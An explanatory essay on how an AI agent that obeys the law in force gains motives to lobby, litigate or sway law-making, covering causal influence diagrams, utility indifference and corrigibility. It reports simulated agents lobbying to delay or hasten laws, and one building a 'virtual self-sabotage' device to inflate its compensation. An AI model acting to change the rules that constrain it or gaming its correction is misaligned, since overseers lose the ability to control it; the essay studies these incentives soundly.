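# Making an AI agent indifferent to its own influence on the law that constrains it

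## What is a constraint tied to the law, and why would an agent want to change the law?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, adjusting its actions as its surroundings change. Developers have built agents that write software, research markets and arrange travel. Some of the things such programs can do, such as misleading a customer or breaking into a computer system, would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them. Legal scholars and computer scientists have therefore proposed building agents that obey the law. In the more ambitious versions, the agent obeys the law as it stands on the day it acts, rather than a fixed list of rules copied from the statute book.

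As a side effect, that proposal can give an agent an incentive to change the law. People and companies often influence the law, and software can too. If a legal rule stands between an agent and its goal, the agent may do better by helping to get the rule repealed or by getting a court to read it narrowly, and it can do so without breaking any law. Researchers have long worried about a similar problem, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal or off-switch, and they have devised several formal designs to remove the incentive. It is less clear whether those designs also work for the law, and stating that question precisely requires a few definitions.

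### Fixed rules and rules that follow the law

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *reward* is a number that scores the results. Designers look for a policy with a high expected reward, which is the average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *constraint* rules out certain actions however much reward they would bring, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Saying that an agent "wants" something, or has a motive for it, is shorthand for saying that policies that bring it about score higher than policies that do not.

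Suppose a company delivers parcels with a drone agent in a place where drones may not fly low over private land without the owner's consent. The designer could write the text of that rule into the agent, where it would stay the same until an engineer edited it. Or the designer could write an instruction such as "do not fly where the law in force forbids it" and leave the agent to look up the law. The second wording is a *legally indexed constraint*, which means that its content depends on what a body of law says at the time. In a model of the agent's world, the *law variable*, or L, records which legal rules are in force at each moment. A legislature changes L when it amends a statute, and a court can change L by reinterpreting one. A landowner who consents to a flight does not change L. Consent changes the facts to which the rule applies, and seeking it is an intended way to comply with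 the rule.

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes AI agents that follow the law in general. In older proposals, engineers would translate a small, fixed set of legal rules into code before switching the system on, which made sense as long as software could not read a statute. Current language models can read and reason about legal texts with some reliability, and search tools give them access to new statutes and cases. A law-following agent would find the applicable rules, track changes in them and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The proposal does not demand perfect obedience to every law, and it allows some legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power.

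Tying a constraint to the law is appealing partly because the constraint then changes when the law does. A drone built around this year's rules would break next year's if the legislature tightened them, and would keep making unnecessary detours if the legislature relaxed them. The larger appeal is legitimacy. Somebody has to decide which limits an agent observes beyond the wishes of its principal, and if the developers decide, the values of a very narrow group would govern everyone's agents. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, the law has a better claim to set these limits than any other single source of values, because elected representatives pass it, courts review it, and settled procedures exist for disputes about its meaning.

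Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the research field on this idea in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They too stress legitimacy, and they count it as an advantage that the target of alignment updates "automatically" as legislatures enact, amend and repeal laws and as courts interpret them. They rightly put "automatically" in quotation marks, because in practice somebody has to update the databases, prompts and filters through which an agent learns the law, and some of these take longer to update than others. The intention is still that the agent gains a constraint when the law becomes stricter and loses one when the law becomes more permissive.

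An agent that loses a constraint whenever the law loosens has something to gain from loosening the law.

### What repeal is worth to the drone

The example and its figures are inventions, chosen to keep the sums short. The drone's later work is worth 10 if low flight has become lawful by then, and 4 if the drone must still detour. If the agent does nothing, the rule disappears with probability 0.1. If the agent spends 1 on lobbying, or on a test case (a lawsuit whose purpose is to get a ruling on the rule), the probability rises to 0.6. Its expected reward is then:

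- without the effort, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6
- with the effort, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 6.6

So the agent gains 2 overall without ever making an unlawful flight. In general, campaigning is worthwhile whenever the rise in the probability of repeal, multiplied by the difference repeal makes, exceeds what the agent gives up to campaign. Here the expected gain is 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the drone gives up 1. It would give up anything up to 3 for this campaign, and it would still give up 1 for a much weaker campaign that raised the chance of repeal only from 0.1 to 0.27. By the same arithmetic, if low flight were lawful and the legislature were considering a ban, the drone would gain by opposing the ban.

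How much an agent gains from changing the law depends on how it treats the law. Compare the drone above with three others. The first ignores the law and bears no sanctions for it. The second has the rule against low flight built in as fixed text. The third is an AI henchman, O'Keefe and colleagues' term for an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law when that serves the principal's interests. Suppose the henchman expects unlawful flying to cost 3 in fines and lawsuits, so its work is worth 7 while the rule stands.

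| Drone | Expected reward without the effort | Expected reward with the effort | Gain from the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Follows a fixed rule | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Henchman | 7.3 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Obeys the law in force | 4.6 | 6.6 | 2 |

The drone that obeys the law in force has the most to gain from changing it. This looks odd at first, but the reason is simple: the henchman can get half of the benefit of low flight (3 of the 6) without repeal, by flying unlawfully and paying the fines, while the obedient drone can only get it by way of repeal. The fixed-rule drone has no reason to lobby at all, and the price of that is a rule that drifts away from the law. So the problem belongs to the combination that the designers were after, strict obedience to a standard that updates. (Real agents do not maximise expected reward exactly. The sums show which conduct the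 objective favours, and a given system may or may not find its way to it.)

The pattern resembles *reward tampering*, in which an agent raises its score by altering whatever produces the score instead of doing the task. In both cases, the agent's actions can change the standard by which it is judged. A causal diagram would show an arrow from the agent's decision to L and another from L to its reward. If the drone altered the database from which it reads the law, that would be ordinary tampering, and everybody would agree that the database was wrong. But if the drone gets the law itself repealed, a database that records the repeal is correct, and the drone's competitors may fly low as well. The designer cannot dismiss the new law as a corrupted reading, because the agent was designed to follow real changes in the law. The designer needs an agent that accepts the new law as binding but had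 nothing to gain from bringing it about.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A designer who worries about the lobbying drone might be after any of these:

- The agent has no motive to change the law.
- The agent never changes the law.
- The agent obeys the law.

An agent can obey the law and still have a motive to change it. The drone in the running example always obeys the law but has such a motive. The drone that ignores the law does not, because repeal would not let it do anything it doesn't already do. It is therefore easy to remove the motive by giving up obedience, but a useful design must achieve both obedience and the lack of a motive.

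An agent can also change the law without having a motive to do so. Even if the drone is perfectly indifferent to repeal and simply delivers parcels, its noise may annoy enough residents that the council tightens the rule, or the council may relax the rule because of the drone's good safety record. The company would have to keep the drone on the ground to rule out every such effect. An agent may even campaign deliberately without a motive of its own, because a principal can order it to lobby, and the agent's indifference does not settle what should happen in that case.

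Forbidding the agent to lobby or litigate addresses the second aim directly and may well be sensible, but it doesn't remove the motive. Repeal is still worth 6 more to the drone than the rule, so the drone still has a reason to use any method of influence that the prohibition doesn't name. It might choose which flight data to publish, or pick flight routes that are likely to provoke a lawsuit from a landowner with a weak case. Whoever writes the prohibition has to anticipate each of these methods, whereas an agent with nothing to gain from repeal has no reason to look for them.

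The proposals for lawful agents start from the third aim. O'Keefe and colleagues describe agents that advance their principals' interests under the side constraint of following the law. The lobbying drone fits this description. The constraint governs how the drone flies, and repealing the rule would serve the company's interest.

### Who has noticed the problem

O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss how an agent should decide whether an action is legal. The agent could predict how a court would rule, but they would not want it to count on bribing or intimidating a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or talking the president into a pardon. These might change the outcome of a case, but they have no bearing on whether the conduct was legal. Similarly, when a federal court in the United States has to apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive,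 it predicts how the state's highest court would rule, and it would plainly be improper to base that prediction on the fact that the swing judge takes bribes.

This standard already provides a small part of what the drone needs, because it refers to the legal system and disregards some of the agent's influence over it. It works well for bribery because the legal question has an answer that the bribe does not affect. An honest test case is harder because, if the company wins, low flight is lawful from then on, and the drone cannot dismiss the ruling as a distortion of what the law "really" was.

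Kolt and colleagues take up the issue more directly among the open questions at the end of their survey. They ask what happens to legal alignment once AI systems help to draft legislation, interpret legal texts and write judicial opinions. They are concerned partly about legitimacy, because people may not accept rules that did not come out of human deliberation or that nobody has publicly explained. They also describe a circular problem in which AI systems in effect write the law that governs them, with no authority to do so. This would weaken legal alignment as a means of keeping control over AI, and it could distort the rule of law. They suggest, as one response, limiting the part that AI systems play in lawmaking and making sure that humans keep the consequential decisions.

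That response would help against an agent that drafts its own regulations, but much less against the drone. In the running example, human legislators cast every vote and human judges write every ruling, and the agent only spends 1 on persuading them. Keeping humans in charge of the final decision does not change what the agent stands to gain by persuading them.

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a lead author of the survey, expects advanced agents to take on several legal roles at once. He expects them to be subjects of the law in practice, whether or not it recognises them as persons. They will also use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and produce and enforce law. An agent that both makes rules and is bound by them has what Kolt calls potentially perverse incentives. His example is an agent that writes lenient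 cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones less strictly, to remove obstacles to its own online transactions.

The drone does not need to hold any such office. A test case is an ordinary use of a court. Kolt notes that agents lack legal personality and standing to sue, but that they could recruit humans to act for them. The drone would hardly need to recruit anyone, since the company that owns it can be the plaintiff.

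Kolt considers hypothetical examples unnecessary because AI systems have already helped write rules. A Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation in 2023. Kolt also cites the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Its authors thank several Claude models for contributing, in many cases with first drafts. These examples are good evidence that AI systems have the opportunity to influence the rules that govern them. They are weaker evidence about motive because Anthropic invited the models to take part, as Kolt stresses, and a company's guidance document is not law.

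Both works compare the situation to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control over the body that is supposed to regulate it. They also mention "legal endogeneity", a sociologist's term for the broader process by which the actors a law is meant to control end up controlling the law. Kolt adds a comparison with the history of the corporation. Once the law recognised companies as legal entities, some became powerful enough to shape the law for their own ends, at times against the public interest. He thinks agents with broad legal rights could follow a similar path.

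The comparison explains the motive well. A firm lobbies against a rule when the rule costs it more than the campaign would, and the drone makes the same calculation. But the drone differs from the firm in two ways. First, a firm that captures its regulator escapes an outside check, but its managers keep whatever scruples they had. For a legally indexed agent, the same legal text is both the outside check and the scruple, so a successful campaign removes both. Second, and more encouragingly, an agent's designer writes its objective and can at least try to write one under which the agent gains nothing from repeal. A legislature that fears capture can restrict firms' lobbying or require them to disclose it, but it cannot change what a firm gains from a weaker rule.

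## Through which routes can a change in the law benefit the agent?

A designer who wants the drone to gain nothing from a change in the law has to know every way such a change could raise its reward. The most obvious is repeal of the low-flight rule, which would open shorter routes. But a new law might also raise the reward without altering that rule, by driving a competitor out of business or giving the drone's company the land along a busy route. Reward tampering researchers track such possibilities by drawing them as a graph, and their method applies fairly directly to the law.

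### How to read a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of an agent's decisions, the things they affect and the agent's objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses three shapes for the nodes. A square is a decision node, where the agent chooses. A diamond is a utility node, a quantity the agent tries to maximize, such as the drone's reward. A circle is a chance node, which represents anything else that matters, such as the weather or the law in force.

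A solid arrow into a circle or diamond means the thing at its tail can affect the thing at its head. A dotted arrow into a square is an information link, which means the agent knows the value at the tail when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. Something that changes over time gets one node for each moment, so a drawing of the drone's world would have one circle for this year's law and another for next year's.

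*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) teaches the method with a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. The recommendation is the square and fitness is the diamond, with a solid arrow from one to the other. Physical activity is a circle, with arrows to fitness and to the step count on the user's fitness tracker. The program can observe the step count but not the activity itself, so the one dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation, and the program's policy can respond only to the step count.

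The drawing contains no numbers, so computing an expected reward requires specifying, for each circle and diamond, the probabilities of its values given the nodes that point to it. Leaving these probabilities out is often an advantage, because nobody knows how likely a council is to repeal a rule, but it is fairly clear that the council's vote affects where a drone may fly. Researchers still use the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of finding out what an AI system knows.

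### A test for incentives that needs no numbers

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something when influencing it is a means of raising the agent's utility. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that an agent can have this incentive over X if and only if some chain of arrows leads from its decision through X to a utility node.

An agent has an incentive to change a law only if the change would benefit it and it can influence the law. Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive to control anything it would be useful to control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no means of doing so. In their example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture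 online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to influence it because nothing the lecturer does can affect it. Similarly, the drone might benefit greatly from the repeal of a national aviation statute and still have no incentive to work for it, if nothing it does could influence the national legislature.

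The test also shows how to remove an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the system may earn more reward by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. If the designers instead reward the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, the posts may still shift opinions as a side effect, but no arrow leads from the shifted opinions to the reward. The predictions must be about the original user, because otherwise earlier posts would again affect the reward through the opinions they changed.

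Formally, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if everything stayed the same except that X turned out as though the agent had made some other choice. In the running example, the drone's best policy is to campaign, which gives it an expected reward of 6.6. If it still campaigned, and still lost 1 in reward for doing so, but the law L turned out as if it had done nothing, its expected reward would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 3.6. The campaign therefore gains the drone 3 through its effect on L.

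A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. The low-flight rule might be so popular that no campaign would make a difference, or the detours so short that repeal would save nothing, and the diagram would look the same. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that every diagram with a suitable chain is compatible with some set of numbers that produces the incentive, so no test that looks only at the arrows could correctly rule out more incentives. Their proof covers an agent that makes a single decision. The drone makes many, although a modeller can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

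The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, which requires calculations like those above. More seriously, a clean result holds only for the world as the diagram shows it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a version of the video game Super Mario in which certain sequences of moves let the player run arbitrary computer code from inside the game. Hardly anyone drawing a diagram of that game would have included an arrow for this. With legislation, a designer can miss arrows for routes far less obscure than that bug.

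### How the drone can affect the law

Lobbying is the best-documented way for an agent to influence the law, L. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether a language model from November 2022 could tell from summaries of bills before the US Congress whether each bill was relevant to a given company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, modestly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "not relevant". The preceding version of the model scored only 52.2%. For the bills it judged relevant, the model then drafted letters asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Models have improved a great deal since then and can now write a persuasive letter to a legislator with little difficulty.

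It is harder to show that such letters change the law. The board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in part of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances. According to Planning Magazine, 20,000 emails to the agency swayed the decision, and journalists, advocates and officials concluded that an AI platform may have helped to generate them. Government Technology reports that the agency found the volume of comments unusual and worried about their authenticity, but too few people answered its inquiry for it to reach a conclusion. The agency's spokeswoman could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board. The case at most suggests that the emails affected the vote, and it doesn't involve an agent lobbying for its own convenience.

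Litigation gives the drone another way to affect L. Kolt describes agents that might sue a supplier for failing to deliver data, or go to court to stop a leak of confidential information. Most such suits don't change L, since the court applies a settled rule to new facts. Where courts do reinterpret a rule, the company's influence depends partly on which cases reach judgment. An agent that handles hundreds of complaints from landowners could settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones. Each settlement would be lawful and even generous, but the courts would mostly see facts that favour drones.

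An agent that helps to draft a law needs even less persuasion, because a single defined term can decide whom a rule covers. Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft legislation nationally, that the US Department of Transportation reportedly has similar plans, and that some US federal judges have used AI output in researching and drafting opinions. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) assembles about 4,500 pairs of a bill and a company it might affect, roughly nine times as many as Nay had, to study how language models phrase legislation strategically. Kolt also expects a few underlying models to power most agents, so the assistant that drafts a drone regulation might run on the same model as the drone that has to obey it. A diagram of only the drone's own decisions would omit this connection.

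The drone can also affect L without addressing a lawmaker. When it has to detour around private land, it could choose routes over a school until residents complained about the rule requiring the detours. Or it could exploit a gap in a local ordinance so openly that the legislature passed a uniform national statute, which might suit the company better than fifty local ones. The diagram therefore has an arrow from ordinary flight decisions to L.

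A designer can break a chain at either end, as a proposal for question-answering systems illustrates. If a trusted system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy, and the system then earns reward for being right. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse a remedy in which a coin toss decides whether people read each answer. If they read it, the system earns nothing, and if nobody reads it, the system earns reward for accuracy. The system can therefore earn reward only when its answer cannot affect the world. A working drone cannot be hidden in the same way, because people will see it, hear it and form opinions about it, and some of them vote. Its designer therefore has to look at the arrows that lead out of L.

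### Four routes from the law to the reward

The works on reward tampering and recommendation draw diagrams for reward functions and for users' opinions, not for statutes. Extending the method to the law, one can separate four routes by which L may affect the drone's reward:

1. **The agent's own permissions:** L → what the drone may do → reward.
2. **Other people's conduct:** L → what rivals, customers and landowners do → reward.
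3. **Ownership:** L → who owns what → what an unchanged rule forbids → reward.
4. **Information:** L ⇢ the drone's later decisions → reward, where the dotted arrow is an information link and L reveals something about the world.

Some designs to prevent reward tampering assume that the standard for judging the agent doesn't affect the rest of the world or reveal anything about it. Both assumptions can be false when that standard is a law.

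The drone used **Route 1** when it campaigned for repeal. These diagrams have no separate symbol for a constraint, so the designer has to represent it with an arrow from L. The arrow can go to the reward, with unlawful flights scored so low that no sensible policy includes one. If software blocks unlawful flights, the arrow goes to the flight that actually takes place. Drawing L merely as something the drone reads before take-off would be a mistake. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that if every chain from a node to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. The diagram would therefore show no motive for repeal, but it would depict the wrong agent, because a drone whose reward did not depend on L in any other way would have no reason to obey the law either.

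**Route 3** leaves the wording of the constraint alone and changes the facts to which it refers. If a new statute turns private strips beside railway lines into public land, the drone may fly low there under the same rule. Writing the rule into the drone as fixed text doesn't close this route, because the drone still has to find out who owns the ground below it, and that depends on the law. The same is true of other kinds of property, such as patents. Kolt imagines a product-design agent that negotiates a licence from patent holders to use their invention. Like a landowner's consent, the licence doesn't change L. A statute that shortened the life of patents would give the agent the same freedom without anyone's consent, so even an agent with a fixed instruction to respect other people's patents would benefit from it.

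**Route 4** gives the drone a different reason to take an interest in the law, which is that a law can provide information, as the step count does in the fitness example. There, the program could benefit if the user exercised more, which improves fitness directly, or if the tracker had better software, which only makes the step count more accurate. Nay argues that legislation carries information about what citizens value. He ranks opinion polls second because pollsters cover only mainstream issues and the wording of a question easily affects the result.

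Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company is considering opening a depot in a town. The depot is worth 4 if the residents tolerate drones and −4 if they resent them. Both are equally likely, so without further information, opening the depot is worth 0 on average. If a council vote on drones would reliably reveal the residents' attitude, the company could open the depot only if it was welcome, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. The agent would therefore give up as much as 2 to have the vote take place, and as far as this route is concerned, it would not care which side won. It would even have a reason not to lobby, because a vote it had influenced would reveal less about the residents.

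A purely informational interest in changing the law is much less worrying than a motive to win. Nay is concerned that the law will stop being a good guide to human values once AI systems influence legislation, and an agent with only this interest needs the law to remain a good guide. Such an agent could still be a nuisance, by putting bills before councils and suits before courts just to see what happened. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make a comparable point about agents that learn their objective from a user. An agent that wants more information might interrogate the user by force.

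### A licensing rule that shuts out a rival

Route 2 causes the most trouble for a designer who has thought only about the drone's own duties. Suppose the city considers a rule that every drone operator must hold a licence. The drone's company already meets the conditions and its only rival cannot. The drone must do exactly what it had to do before, so its constraint is no looser, but without the rival its work brings in 3 more. Spending 1 on a campaign raises the probability of the rule from 0.1 to 0.6. The rule then contributes the following to the drone's expected reward:

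- without the campaign, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3
- with the campaign, 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8

The net gain is 0.5, smaller than the gain of 2 from the campaign for repeal, but the same campaign yields a net gain whenever the rule is worth more than 2 to the agent. The chain runs from the campaign to L, then to the rival's business, and then to the drone's reward. In a diagram with one decision-maker, the rival's conduct is just another circle. To include the rival's own plans, a modeller can use a multi-agent influence diagram, which gives each party its own squares and diamonds. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits the idea to Koller and Milch. This would show that the rival has a reason to campaign against the rule, but the drone's chain would remain.

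The drone would gain 0.5 from the licensing rule however it treats the law, because the rule binds its rival either way. The drone that ignores the law and the drone with the fixed rule had no reason to campaign for repeal, but both would gain as much from the licensing rule as the drone that obeys the law in force.

If a designer cut route 1 completely, changes in the drone's own permissions would not affect its reward. If shorter flight paths were the only benefit of repeal, a campaign against the low-flight rule would then take 1 from the drone's reward and add nothing, but the campaign for the licensing rule would still add 0.5. Cutting route 1 alone therefore leaves a motive to lobby, one that human lobbyists know well. Nay's first letter, written for a drug company, simply supported a bill on drug-price negotiation and included little that would help the company. To get a better letter,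 he added to the prompt that the company generally does not want restrictions on its products, which is route 1, and that it wants to position itself better than its competitors, which is route 2. An objective that ignored every benefit arriving through L would deal with both routes, but it would be much harder to design.

A partial cut meant to stop the drone from campaigning against the low-flight rule can give it a motive to campaign for the rule. Repeal would let competitors fly low too. Suppose the 6 that repeal is worth to the drone consists of 8 from its own shorter flight paths and −2 from customers lost to faster competitors. Cutting route 1 removes the 8 and leaves the −2, so the drone is now better off if the rule stays. If the probability of repeal were 0.6 and the drone could lower it to 0.1 by spending 0.5 on a campaign, it would gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

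## Does it help to compensate the agent for every change in the law?

A designer can leave the arrows from the law to the reward in place and cancel their effect by adding a correction to the agent's objective. If a repeal makes the drone better off by 6, the designer subtracts 6 from its score, and if a ban makes it worse off by 6, the designer adds 6. Researchers call this *utility indifference* because the correction leaves the agent neither better nor worse off when a given event happens.

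Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in a 2010 technical report. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues, examined it as a way to build a safe shutdown button. An agent that earns reward by working has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it may press the button itself. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does nothing to prevent or cause the press, builds only agents that also shut down, and otherwise does its normal work. They called an agent that accepts correction in this way *corrigible*. The designer wants most of the same things from the drone, with a change in the law in place of the button press.

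### The corrective reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general formula for the compensation. Their example is a robot at a concert where nobody under 18 may buy alcohol. The robot's first job is to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough, and its second is to sell drinks later to anyone wearing one. A robot that maximises its total reward from both jobs gives everybody a wristband, for an average reward of 0.99 per visitor. If it gave wristbands only to visitors who looked old enough, it would get about 0.50. The designer wants the robot to do the first job as if there were no second job, and then to do the second job properly.

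At the moment of the switch, the agent receives a *corrective reward*:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

- R is the reward function before the change, and R′ is the one after it.
- h is the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done up to just after the change.
- π is the agent's own policy.
- V(R′, π, h) is the total reward the agent can expect under R′ if it follows π from there on.
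- V*(R, h) is the highest total that any policy could expect under R from the same point.

The agent thus receives what it could have expected under the old reward function and gives up what it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove in their Theorem 17 that an agent maximising R′ + C behaves optimally for R up to the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. Before the change, the expected reward under R′ appears in the agent's calculation with a plus sign and, inside C, with a minus sign. The two cancel, and only V*(R, h) remains. After the change, C is a fixed sum that the agent can't alter, so the agent maximises R′.

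In the running example, with its invented figures, R is the drone's reward with low flight forbidden and R′ its reward with low flight allowed. On repeal, C = 4 − 10 = −6. The drone's expected reward is then:

- without lobbying, 0.1 × (10 − 6) + 0.9 × 4 = 4
- with lobbying, 0.6 × (10 − 6) + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 3

The drone doesn't lobby. If the legislature repeals the rule anyway, the drone loses the 6 whatever it does next. It then flies low, because that leaves it with 10 − 6 = 4, while continuing to detour would leave it with 4 − 6 = −2. So the designer gets a drone that obeys the law and has no motive to change it. But the company's real expected earnings are 4.6, compared with 6.6 if the drone had lobbied.

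Theorem 17 doesn't quite cover this case. It assumes that the change comes at a time fixed in advance and that the agent has a correct model of the world, whereas here repeal may never come and the drone can influence whether it does. The calculation still works because the drone ends up with 4 whether or not the law is repealed, however likely repeal is.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extends the proof to a change that the agent can hasten or delay. Holtman is the only author in this literature who connects the design to legislation. His simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, and then it loses 2 for each petrol car. In a footnote, Holtman suggests reading the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the rewards as profit margins. In each step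 the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby. If it never lobbies, people press the button at the end of step 6.

Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay even when each effort postponed the law by only a tenth of a step. When each effort postponed it by one and a half steps or more, the law never took effect. With the correction, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five lobbying strengths Holtman reports, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the law took effect. The simulation supports the calculation for the drone, but with a large reservation, because the law in Holtman's factory changes only the agent's own reward and nobody else reacts to it.

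### A ban that the drone can see coming

An agent that neither gains nor loses by a change in the law also has no reason to prepare for one. Suppose low flight is lawful and a ban is 90% likely. The drone's work is worth 10 without a ban and 1 with one, because its battery is too small for long detours. A compliance kit with a larger battery costs 0.5 and raises the value of its work under the ban to 4. If the ban comes, compensation brings the drone's total back up to 10 by adding 9 if it doesn't have the kit and 6 if it does.

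| | Ordinary drone | Compensated drone |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the kit | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.1 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |
| Does not buy it | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 | 10 |

The ordinary drone buys the kit, but the compensated drone doesn't. Most of the compensated drone's 10 is compensation, which the company cannot spend. The company expects real earnings of 1.9 when it could have had 4.1. This can happen even if the drone knows that the ban is coming.

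Holtman's agent made the same mistake. In one run, it upgraded its petrol-car line in the last step before the law took effect and never used the upgrade. In another, it wouldn't give up a single petrol car to protect the machinery it would soon need for electric ones, and it built nothing from step 10 onwards. To fix this, Holtman adds a large penalty that applies whenever an agent working under the new rules would expect to earn less than some minimum. The penalty doesn't depend on whether or when the law takes effect, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

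With a minimum of 3, the drone would buy the kit. But to calculate earnings under the ban, the designer must know the ban's terms in advance, which is harder with a bill still in committee than with a shutdown button. The minimum also doesn't depend on how likely the ban is. The drone would spend 0.5 on the kit even if the ban had only a 1% chance of passing, in which case the kit would bring in just 0.03 on average.

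Another option is to compensate the agent for only part of the change. Holtman tried a 90% correction, which made the agent take some account of the coming law but also gave it a weak motive to lobby. With a 90% correction, the drone wouldn't buy the kit, which would be worth only 0.9 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.27 to it. At 80% the kit is worth 0.54 and the drone buys it. Repeal of the low-flight rule is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to the drone, so a campaign that raises the probability of repeal by 0.5 is worth 0.6. The drone would pay for that campaign at a price of 0.5 but not at 1. Lowering the percentage therefore gives the agent more reason to prepare for the coming law but also more reason to lobby, and the right percentage depends on prices that the designer would have to guess.

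A variant called *causal indifference* does better. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit it to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its expected rewards in two hypothetical cases, in which somebody else has set the instruction one way or the other, and its own actions cannot change the weights. If the designer gives the ban a weight of 0.9, taken from an outside forecast, the drone compares 4.1 with 1.9, just as the ordinary drone does, and buys the kit. A campaign would not change the weights, so the drone would gain nothing by spending 1 on it. Carey and Everitt classify the design as a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores those along others. The forecast has to stay independent of the drone, because the drone would regain its incentive to campaign if the forecaster revised the 0.9 after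 seeing the campaign.

### A law has no button

Someone presses a shutdown button at a definite moment, but a statute changes the law in stages. The legislature votes, an executive signs, the text takes effect months later, and a court may narrow it the year after. The designer must decide which of these events triggers the compensation, and a mistake can create a new incentive. Holtman simulated a correction that compared the two reward functions from one step too early. The last nine petrol cars before the law then counted as +2 each on one side of the subtraction and −2 each on the other, which gave the agent an undeserved bonus of 36 when the law arrived. When its lobbying was powerful enough, the agent lobbied to bring the law forward and collect the bonus sooner.

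Court rulings are harder to handle than votes. If the correction applies only when the legislature amends the statute, a ruling that the statute never covered delivery drones would give the drone the same freedom as repeal without triggering the correction. The drone would then gain nothing from lobbying but as much as before from a test case, so its efforts would move from the legislature to the courts. The designer could count every ruling as a possible change in the law, but would then have to calculate a correction for each one, including the many that leave the law as it was. Ignoring small changes would save work but open another gap. If the software disregards any change worth less than 1, ten exemptions worth 0.6 each would give the drone the full 6 with no correction.

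Errors in the size of the payment matter less than errors in its trigger, at least when campaigns are expensive. If the designer charges the drone 5 for a repeal that is worth 6, the campaign is worth 0.5 to the drone but costs it 1. The drone would start to lobby only if the charge fell short by more than 2. Cheaper campaigns leave much less room for error. Holtman also tried to balance the factory agent's incentives by manually adjusting what it earned for an electric car after the law. At a value of 2 the agent left the law alone, at 1.5 it lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier law. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise calculating the payment from the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, because the agent acts on what it expects.

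If the calculation uses the agent's model, however, the agent may find ways to influence the result. Holtman found one while trying to complete his proof. When the law arrives, his correction subtracts the reward that an agent with only the post-law reward function could obtain. The factory agent therefore had a reason to build a device that would detect such an agent and sabotage its production. The device would never be triggered, because the real agent always contained the combined reward function, but it reduced the amount subtracted and so increased the compensation. Holtman calls this *virtual self-sabotage*. In his simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier law. He fixed the problem by changing how the agent models its successor, so that no device could distinguish the modeled agent from the real one. For the drone, the equivalent would be anything that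 makes low flight less rewarding in the calculation without affecting its real flights.

### Gains that come through other people

The formula starts both of its predictions from the same history h, in which the law has already changed. This works for a button, because pressing it affects little besides the agent. But when a law changes, rivals, customers and landowners also change their behavior. Both predictions include the effects of that behavior, so those effects cancel out, and the compensation leaves out whatever the agent gains or loses from them.

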